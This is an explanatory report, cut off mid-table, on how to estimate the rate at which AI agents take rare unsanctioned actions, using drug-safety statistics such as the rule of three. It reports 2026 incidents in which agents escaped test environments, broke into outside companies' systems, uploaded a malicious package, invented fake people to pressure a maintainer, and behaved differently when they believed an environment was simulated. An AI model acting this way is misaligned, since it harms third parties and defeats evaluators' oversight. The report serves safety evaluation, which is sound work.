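# Estimating how often AI agents take rare unsanctioned actions

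## The question, and what drug-safety monitoring offers it

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The companies that build agents and the organisations that test them keep records of what the agents do. In nearly all of these records the agent does its task, well or badly, but in a few it does something nobody authorised, such as breaking into a stranger's server. Estimating how often this happens is a problem in the statistics of rare events. The evaluator typically has many records, few or no cases, and an imperfect way of finding any that exist.

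Two collections from 2026 differ greatly in scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set seven models to work on simulated networks from which they could reach the open internet, for a total of 122 attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the attempts. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. After learning that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access, the developer Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents.

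Many evaluators are in a third position, with a few thousand records and no incidents. They can say how high the rate could still be, but reporting it as zero would be a mistake, because the next thousand records might contain a case. Describing that upper limit requires a few terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop | Each of AISI's 122 attempts |
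| Transcript | The stored record of a run, with the agent's messages, written reasoning and tool calls | The log of one of those attempts |
| Evaluation corpus | The whole collection of transcripts behind an estimate | All 122 logs together |
| Unsanctioned action (violation) | An action outside what the agent's operators authorised, whatever the agent believed or intended | An agent uploads a malicious package to a public software library |
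| Rate | The probability that a run contains at least one violation | 10 runs in 122, or about 8%; the count of 19 actions plays no part |
| Upper bound | The highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level | No violation in 3,000 runs: at most about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence |
| Confidence level | How often, over many repetitions, the method gives a bound that is high enough | At 95%, no more than 5 evaluations in 100 give a bound below the true rate |
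| Reviewer | Whoever or whatever judges a transcript | A keyword filter, a model or a person |
| Sensitivity | The share of true violations that a reviewer or review process finds | 15 found out of 20: 75% |
| Specificity | The share of clean runs that a reviewer correctly passes as clean | 980 passed out of 1,000: 98% |

If an evaluator runs an agent 3,000 times and sees no unsanctioned actions, they can exclude rates above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, about 5 of every 100 such tests would find nothing, and at higher rates even fewer would. People often misread this upper bound as the likely rate, but the test gives no reason to think so, and the true rate could be one in a million.

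Anthropic's searches illustrate a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, led to only three of the four incidents now known because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Its sensitivity was therefore 75% at best, and lower if a fifth incident exists. The later search began with an automatic scan for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. Since almost all of the 481 million contained no violations, the scan had a specificity of about 98% as a filter for violations. Claude, the second-stage reviewer, still had to go through the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

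### Why medicine met the problem first

Drug regulators have worked with this arithmetic for decades. If a side effect occurs in 1 person in 10,000, each participant in a 3,000-person trial has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding it. The chance that all 3,000 avoid it is 0.9999^3,000, or about 0.74, so the trial has only about a 26% chance of showing even one case. Raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 participants. A single case would still be weak evidence that the drug caused it, since most illnesses also occur in people who never took the drug.

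The thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, in which a sedative taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects, made the consequences plain. The World Health Organization responded in 1968 with a programme through which countries share reports of individual cases, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, 2025). Pharmacovigilance means monitoring a drug once people are using it. It remains the main way to discover rare harms, since unexpected and rare reactions emerge mostly after a drug has reached the market, according to the WHO handbook *Safety monitoring of medicinal products*.

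Regulators also needed a common language for frequency. The European Commission, in its guideline on product information, sorts side effects into five classes:

| Class | Share of people affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The Commission bars drug manufacturers from writing "isolated cases" or assuring readers that side effects "are normally rare". The same rule would suit AI incident reports. AISI correctly writes that the "overwhelming majority" of its runs went as intended, but a harm found in 10 of 122 runs would count as common on the scale used for drug side effects.

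One rule in the guideline applies almost exactly to an evaluator who has observed no violations. When doctors report a reaction that no clinical study has shown, the manufacturer must calculate an upper bound on its frequency rather than treat it as zero. The manufacturer adds up the participants in every study that could have detected the reaction, then divides three by that total (the "rule of three"). In the Commission's example, no cases among 3,600 people give an upper bound of 1 in 1,200. The label lists the reaction as "rare" because the classification uses the highest frequency the data allow.

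### From a report to a warning

Surveillance of an approved drug starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that it caused harm sends a report to the manufacturer or a national authority. Staff there sort the report, enter it in a database, check its quality and assess it medically. They then send it to larger databases such as the European Union's EudraVigilance or the WHO's VigiBase.

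Analysts search these databases for signals. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a drug and an event, likely enough to be worth checking. Analysts can read every report in a small database, but in a large one they also use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event appears with one drug more often than expected from the rest of the data.

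Analysts then check the signal in several rounds. First they remove duplicate reports and see whether the drug's label already mentions the reaction. They also check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether something else could explain it, and whether higher doses made it worse. The evidence is particularly good when a patient's reaction stopped after they stopped the drug and returned when they resumed it, which pharmacologists call a positive rechallenge. If the evidence holds up, a national authority or an appointed expert has 30 days to decide whether the EU's safety committee, PRAC, should examine the matter. Referral to PRAC means only that the question deserves study. PRAC then weighs all the available evidence, including trials, population studies and the literature, before it recommends any action.

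Few signals get that far. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,254 potential signals in 2024, according to its figures as summarised by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS). PRAC assessed 71 confirmed signals, and 32 of those led to a change in a drug's product information.

A recent case shows how patient reports can lead to an estimate of risk. In the summer of 2024, Danish patients using semaglutide, the active substance in the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, began to report NAION, an eye condition that can destroy sight. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*, two studies based on Danish health registers followed, and the agency then urged PRAC to open a review. The agency had received 28 reports by the end of May 2025. In June, the European Medicines Agency's *PRAC concludes eye condition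 NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reported that the drug may cause the condition in up to 1 in 10,000 users. Large population studies had found that adults with type 2 diabetes who took the drug had roughly twice the risk, which adds about one case for every 10,000 people treated for a year. The patient reports drew attention to the possible side effect, but the estimate of the added risk came from studies with data on how many people had taken the drug.

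### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

That division of labour exists because a reporting database has no denominator. It includes people who fell ill and told someone, but not those who took the drug without harm. Analysts can try to estimate the denominator from sales or prescription figures, but these are also incomplete. The German study *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* used reimbursed prescriptions, which omit drugs given in hospital or bought over the counter. The European Commission therefore forbids manufacturers from using reporting rates to assign a frequency class.

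The numerator is no better, because most harms go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were also mostly unreported, with a median of 85% across the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. Purely as arithmetic, the 28 Danish reports would imply about 470 real cases if 94% went unreported, about 160 at 82%, and about 1,400 at 98%.

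No standard correction factor can fix under-reporting, because the share of cases reported varies too much. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national programme received reports of about 4%. It also cites an Australian hospital where staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The German study of children and adolescents notes that reporting also varies with media attention, how new the drug is and who does the reporting. Reports may therefore double because of publicity, even if harm has not increased.

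An evaluation corpus avoids much of this. The evaluator knows how many transcripts the corpus contains, including those without incidents. Reviewers miss violations, just as doctors fail to report reactions, but a missed violation stays in the corpus, where a second reviewer can find it. Anthropic found its fourth incident this way, months after it happened. An evaluator can therefore measure its own under-reporting, which a drug regulator can do only through a separate study of patients.

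Even when the number of transcripts is known, the estimated rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. Three incidents in the 141,000 transcripts where Anthropic first believed that Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test is 1 in 47,000. The first rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts from quite different work.

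In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar reporting system for AI, with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for milder ones. They argue that many AI risks depend on context and appear only after release, so testing before release cannot catch them. Such a system could cover uses that are missing from every evaluator's corpus. Like drug-safety reports, however, these reports would miss some cases and lack a denominator, so they would be more useful for warning of problems than for estimating rates.

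Agents have another advantage over patients because an evaluator can run them again, whereas doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a second dose of a drug that nearly killed them. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts and altered the evidence in front of them. One unreleased model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Reruns like these are good evidence about causes, but they do not give the overall rate, because the evaluator chose the starting points for the reason that something had gone wrong there.

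Drug regulators have an easier job in that a drug's active substance stays the same for as long as it is on sale, so evidence about it accumulates over decades. AI models change within months and sometimes weeks. By the time Anthropic published its assessment of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, it was already testing Mythos 5.1. In a simulated version of the same kind of task, the older model took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time and the newer one roughly 30%. A rate measured on one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next, and each new version starts with no runs from which to estimate its own rate.

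The other difficulty is that an agent may notice it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a patient's liver breaks down a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. In Anthropic's simulated version, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real use. AISI cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how likely such behaviour is outside testing. More runs of the same test would tighten the upper bound but would not show whether agents behave the same way in real use.

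To make a sound estimate, an evaluator first defines what counts as a violation, what counts as a run, and which runs gave the agent an opportunity to commit a violation. The evaluator then works out how many runs the desired bound requires, allows for runs that depend on one another, and corrects for violations that reviewers miss and actions they wrongly flag. Comparisons between models and monitoring over time make sense only after these steps. The last and hardest judgement is how far a rate measured in tests applies to ordinary use.

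## Deciding what counts as a violation, a run and an opportunity

Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, several organisations searched their records for agents that had attacked outsiders. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, in an environment with no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to get online, and attacked Hugging Face's systems looking for a way to cheat on the benchmark.

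Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. It attacked the same company in four of these runs and a different company in each of the other two, so Anthropic reports three incidents. In all six runs, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

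Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a seventh run, the January incident that the July search had missed. Anthropic noticed the overlooked batch in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran a wider search of 481 million transcripts and found no further cases "of similar or worse severity".

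On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The test compared an older simulated network with a new one. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5, 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 used five other models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

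METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations, and wrote on 31 August that it had no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties. The statement doesn't include the number of runs, so readers can't use it to calculate an upper bound on the rate.

### Why the published counts give such different rates

Dividing the published counts by the published totals gives four rates:

| Count | Divided by | Result |
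|---|---|---|
| 10 runs with an unsanctioned action (AISI) | 122 runs | 8.2%, or about 1 in 12 |
| 6 runs with a break-in (Anthropic, July) | 141,006 runs | About 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents (Anthropic, July) | 141,006 runs | About 1 in 47,000 |
| 7 runs with a break-in (Anthropic, September) | About 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 69 million |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the first rate is more than five million times the last, and none of them is the single correct rate at which AI agents attack outsiders.

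Part of the difference comes from the unit being counted. The second and third rows use the same evidence, and the rate halves only because four attacks on one company count once instead of four times. The choice of unit matters far more in OpenAI's case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used a shared message board that OpenAI had never sanctioned, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. These events can be counted as one incident or, if each agent is a run, as about 700 runs with an attack. If using the message board also counts as a violation, there were roughly 1,200 runs with a violation.

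| Unit | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 19 | No published total | No published total |
| Runs | 10 | 7 | About 700 |
| Incidents | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The rates also differ in how often agents had the opportunity to commit a violation. An agent can attack an outside company over the internet only if it can get online, and all 122 of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic's July search aimed for a similar denominator by taking only runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The 481 million transcripts also include reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, helpers that an agent starts for part of its task. Subagent logs distort the rate further, because one run with five subagents may leave six transcripts.

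Counting runs that gave the agent no opportunity for a violation is most misleading when an evaluator has found no violations. Suppose 10,000 runs contain no violation, but the violation requires an internet connection and only 600 of the runs had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the violation rate of about 1 in 3,300 if all 10,000 runs are counted, and 1 in 200 if only the 600 are. The second bound is the correct one for agents with a connection, because the other 9,400 runs could not have contained a violation.

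Even Anthropic's July denominator may be too broad. All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, and the published figures do not separate those exercises from the rest. If, hypothetically, those exercises made up 10,000 of the 141,006 runs, six break-ins would be a rate of about 1 in 1,700.

The January run came from the overlooked batch, so it was not among the 141,006 runs in the July figures. Including it raises the count to 7, but the denominator must then include every run in the overlooked batch as well as the 141,006. Anthropic has not published the size of that batch. The combined rate is higher than the July rate if the batch held fewer than about 23,500 runs, and lower if it held more.

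An evaluator who has not searched a batch of runs should leave it out of the denominator and say that the rate does not cover it. Finding every batch at the start is better. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. An evaluator could check such a search against an independent list from server or billing records.

AISI's overall rate of 8.2% also depends on how often it ran each model. Mythos 5 had violations in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and the other models together had one run with violations.

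Finally, the organisations set different thresholds for severity. Anthropic's headline figures cover runs in which Claude gained access to a real system, whereas AISI also counted attempts. AISI's worst case barely meets Anthropic's threshold. According to the diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces, the maintainer refused the malicious code, and the agent gained only brief access to an isolated environment where a suspicious member of the public had opened the code.

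OpenAI's threshold was higher still. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had found a small number of cases in which models used exposed passwords or keys to enter individual accounts on other services. A count limited to break-ins to whole platforms would exclude these cases.

A lower threshold for what counts as a violation can change the result greatly. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, the model behaved recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and excused this on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The websites and applications were in fact simulated, so no outsider was harmed. Anthropic's count of break-ins rightly omits these episodes, but an evaluator interested in recklessness itself would want to include them.

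### Writing the definitions before counting

An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by settling the definitions before anyone reads the transcripts. The first definition, of the event, should describe what the agent did and to whom, so that a reviewer can apply it without guessing at motives. For hacking exercises it might read: "The agent makes a tool call that would, if it worked, probe, enter or alter a computer system outside the exercise, or deceive a person outside it."

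Two reviewers who accept that sentence may still disagree about particular transcripts, so the definition also needs rulings on borderline cases. The 2026 incidents supply several:

| Borderline case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent downloads a hacking tool from a public website | Clean | AISI opened the internet for this purpose |
| The agent considers creating another fake identity but does not do it | Clean, with a note | The agent made no tool call |
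| The agent scans thousands of outside addresses and tries to enter none | Violation, lowest severity | It probed strangers' systems |
| The agent breaks into a company, realises that the company is real, and stops | Violation | The break-in came before the agent stopped |

Reviewers should give each violation a severity level, such as probe, attempted entry, entry or lasting damage. The evaluator can then report a rate at each level after reading the transcripts once. Anyone comparing the result with Anthropic's would use the rate for entry and above.

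The run is usually the best unit for measuring how often violations happen. A per-run rate estimates the probability that an agent will commit a violation during a task, which is what most people want to know. It also keeps the later statistics simple, because each run either contains a violation or does not.

Actions are harder to count consistently. If an agent creates a fake account, uses it to praise its own malicious code and then emails the maintainer, a reviewer could record one action or three. AISI warns that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and clustered into a few connected behaviours. Incidents are a useful unit for listing victims to notify, but a poor numerator for a per-run rate. Dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs gives half the observed proportion of runs with a break-in, because six runs contained one.

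Agent-hours are useful when runs vary greatly in length. Suppose two evaluators each find violations in 5 of 1,000 runs. The first evaluator's runs last ten minutes each, or about 167 hours in total, which gives one violation every 33 hours. The second evaluator's runs last 20 hours each, or 20,000 hours in total, which gives one violation every 4,000 hours. Their rates per run are the same, but their rates per hour differ by a factor of 120.

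Run length matters in practice, since each of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But a rate per hour can mislead readers who assume the risk is the same in every hour. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it turned to a real company, whereas Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions. An evaluator who reports agent-hours should also say when in the runs the violations occurred.

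The evaluator then decides which runs belong in the denominator. This should depend on how the test was set up, not on what the agent did. Suppose 1,000 runs had an open connection, agents used it in 50 of them, and in 5 of those 50 they attacked an outsider. The rate per opportunity is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Dividing by 50 gives 10%, but that rate applies only to runs in which the agent had already gone online.

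For the same reason, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's automatic scan flagged for signs of internet access cannot be used as a count of opportunities. The scan may have missed agents that had a connection but ignored it, and a web address in a transcript does not prove that the agent had a live connection.

Identifying opportunities from the intended set-up can leave out runs in which violations occurred, as OpenAI's case shows. Its test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, so a denominator limited to runs set up with open internet access would have excluded all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator can avoid this by counting escape from the test environment as a violation in itself. Every run in that environment is then an opportunity, even if the agent never tried to escape.

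The evaluator should fix all of these choices before looking at the results. The same transcripts can support very different figures, so an evaluator who chose afterwards could make the test look reassuring or alarming. AISI's investigation identified no real-world harm, so counting harmful runs gives 0 in 122. Counting incidents gives 1 per 122 runs, or 0.8%. Counting runs with an unsanctioned action gives 8.2%, or 21% for Mythos 5 alone.

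The first case often turns up before anyone has written a definition. AISI examined this evaluation because its security team had caught an agent misbehaving in it, and AISI was still auditing its past evaluations when it published the count. A test examined because something went wrong will tend to overstate the rate across all of an organisation's tests. AISI's other evaluations also had tighter network controls, so their agents may have had less opportunity to misbehave.

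One solution is to draft the definition from the first case and a small sample of transcripts, then count violations only in runs that weren't used for drafting. If reviewers later find an unforeseen kind of behaviour, the evaluator can amend the definition and reapply it to every transcript already read. The report should then give the count under both versions.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

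The most contentious case is an agent that appears to think its target is simulated. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

An honest mistake should count as a violation, even if that seems unfair, because reviewers would otherwise have to know which mistakes were honest. Anthropic's experience suggests that they often cannot. In July, Anthropic relied largely on Claude's written reasoning and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour by the model. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and that it should not have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own words.

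In one experiment behind that change, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the output of each tool call without the rest of the transcript. They judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions.

A rule based on belief could therefore have produced different counts in July and September from the same transcripts. If it had accepted the model's statements, it would also have excluded the Mythos 5 run, which worries Anthropic most, while keeping the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. The definition proposed above counts all five. Reviewers can use a separate field to record what each agent said about its surroundings, which helps to explain why the violation happened.

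A stronger objection arises when the prompt never states the limits of the task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) read AISI's prompt and argued that the models broke no rules and only found loopholes in them. The facts partly support him. AISI acknowledges that it never specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. If a violation means breaking a stated rule, many of the 2026 cases do not count.

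The disagreement is about whether an action counts as permitted when the evaluator has said nothing about it. Attacks on outsiders cannot, because the evaluator has no authority to permit them. AISI did not own the software project that its agent tried to corrupt, so even an explicit instruction from AISI would not have authorised the attack.

Schneier's objection is stronger for actions inside the evaluator's own network. Suppose a prompt tells an agent to find a hidden file by any method, and the agent takes it from a server that the evaluator forgot to lock. A reviewer would have little basis for calling that a violation. The evaluator should therefore list the permitted systems and methods in advance and create a separate category for cases the list does not settle. With 10 clear violations and 6 unsettled cases in 1,000 runs, the evaluator would report a rate of 1.0% without the unsettled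 cases and 1.6% with them.

An agent's own view of what it may do is a poor guide to what counts as a violation. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 partway through its attack whether it had authorisation, the model answered yes 75% of the time. Asked next who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

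Reviewers should still record whether the prompt stated the limits, because clearer instructions might prevent some violations. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly said which systems were part of the exercise. Separate rates for runs with and without stated limits would give some evidence of whether clearer instructions help.

How to count failed attempts is easier to decide. Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the defences it meets, and in AISI's worst case the defence was an alert maintainer. The same agent might succeed against a less careful maintainer, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. An evaluator who wants to know how agents behave should therefore count the attempt and record the outcome separately.

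Counting runs that include an attempt also makes the total less sensitive to later corrections. Anthropic first reported that one of its models had broken into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to several attempts and one successful entry. The correction lowered the number of systems entered but didn't change the number of runs with a violation.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible, and used a command to abandon it. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a stranger's machine.

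That run counts as a violation because the model entered a system without authorisation, but it is weak evidence of how often agents do this when they are able to quit. Similarly, in some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended task. Runs with an impossible task or a broken exit are still opportunities and belong in the denominator. The evaluator should mark them and report their rate separately, so that readers can see how many of the violations came from faulty tests.

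## How many runs are needed to bound a rate

Once an evaluator has settled what counts as a violation and which runs belong in the denominator, the upper bound on the rate follows from one equation. If the true rate is p, each run has a probability of 1 − p of containing no violation. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

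(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is good even for small tests. After 20 clean runs, 3/n gives 15% and the exact equation gives 14%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) introduced doctors to this rule of three in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. No patient in any series had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, with the highest bounds coming from the smallest series. A bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to about 25 operations without such an outcome. It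 reflects how few operations were recorded and doesn't suggest that the surgeons were worse than those with longer records.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean runs an evaluator needs to exclude a given rate:

| Rate to exclude | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
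| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 461,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

Lowering the upper bound on the rate tenfold takes ten times as many runs, but raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 54% more.

In an invented example, a developer runs a coding agent 100,000 times with a working internet connection, and reviewers confirm no violations. The upper bound is 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. If customers started a million runs a day and the rate stayed the same, the upper bound would be 30 violations a day. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the reviewers missed nothing, and that the developer fixed the number of runs in advance.

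Statistical software may print a slightly higher bound for the same data. Many programs calculate a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. When the count is zero, the rate cannot be lower than the estimate, so the interval is an upper bound at 97.5% confidence, as the software company GraphPad explains in *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero*. In the invented example, such a program would print 3.7 in 100,000.

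Adding bounds together causes a larger error. Suppose the developer looked for five kinds of violation in the 100,000 runs and found none. Each kind has an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, and these add up to 15 in 100,000. But since no run contained a violation of any kind, the bound on the total rate is also 3 in 100,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several worst-case figures gives a result more pessimistic than the stated confidence level implies.

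### When the count is not zero

The same reasoning works after reviewers have found some violations. With k violations in n runs, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time. When violations are rare, their number follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly. The Poisson distribution depends only on the expected number of violations, m, which is n × p. For one observed violation, the equation is:

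e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.74, so the upper bound is 4.74/n. Each further violation adds a term to the equation and raises the multiplier:

| Violations found | Multiplier, one-sided 95% | Upper bound in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.3 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.8 in 100,000 |

If violations are more common, the evaluator should use the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit. A spreadsheet can calculate it with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). For one violation in 100 runs, the exact limit is 4.66%, compared with 4.74% from the Poisson multiplier.

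A count above zero also gives a lower limit on the rate. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or 4.3 per 100,000. For a two-sided 95% range, the lower limit is 2.20 expected break-ins, the level at which six or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 13.06, the level at which six or fewer would be equally unlikely. Dividing both by 141,006 gives a range of about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 runs. The true uncertainty is wider because four of the six runs attempted the same exercise and were hardly independent.

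The top of that range is almost six times the bottom, even though the test had more than 140,000 runs. The relative width of the range depends on the number of violations. With 100 violations, whether in 10,000 runs or 10 million, the 95% range would run from 81 to 122 expected violations, or roughly 20% either side of the estimate.

Evaluators should avoid the textbook formula that adds and subtracts about two standard errors, because it relies on the normal distribution. It gives a lower limit below zero for three violations and a range from zero to zero for none, as if the test had shown that violations were impossible. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises studies by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution to calculate how many miles self-driving cars must drive, because it is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes.

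### What the prior changes

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this agent's rate is below the bound, but the evaluator must first choose a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the test. A 95% confidence level does not mean that this probability is 95%.

The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which carries roughly as much information as having already seen a violations in a + b runs. After r violations in n new runs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). With plenty of violations, the data swamp any reasonable prior. With none, the choice of a has a large effect on the answer, as it does here for the invented developer's 100,000 clean runs:

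| Prior | Average of the updated distribution | Rate with a 95% chance of being high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 1.0 in 100,000 | 3.0 in 100,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5): a standard "neutral" prior | 0.5 in 100,000 | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| Pessimistic: like 2 violations in 50,000 earlier runs | 1.3 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| Optimistic: like 0.1 violations in 10,000 earlier runs | 0.09 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 |

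The uniform prior gives almost exactly the same upper limit as the rule of three, but the Jeffreys prior, which is also meant to be neutral, gives a limit more than a third lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that neither prior is neutral when the count is zero. Both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a serious drug reaction.

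Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on real knowledge. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an older dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new dye has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk. They instead assume that the new dye is probably similar to the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

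That limit is sixteen times lower than the rule of three's, and the difference comes from the prior. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example in which the prior supplies almost the whole conclusion. Engineers have tested a program for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. They can conclude this only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test, so the test raises their estimate by just four percentage points.

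Ignoring everything known before a test is unrealistic too. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without taking many precautions, and that those precautions are some evidence of safety. Similarly, training an agent to stay within its task is some evidence that it will. But a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in choosing an optimistic prior. Published results should therefore give the rule-of-three bound first, with any Bayesian limit beside it, along with the prior and the evidence for that prior.

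An upper bound can also mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out the chance that she was ill, Winkler and colleagues needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule-of-three bound, about 1 in 4,300, gave a 1.8% chance of illness, while their best estimate, 1 in 14,000, gave 5.3%. The cautious bound therefore made illness look about a third as likely as the best estimate did. An evaluator faces the same calculation when a reviewer that has never raised a false alarm flags its first transcript.

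### Planning the test

"How many runs do we need?" can mean several things, and the answers differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Question | For a rate of 1 in 1,000 | For a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
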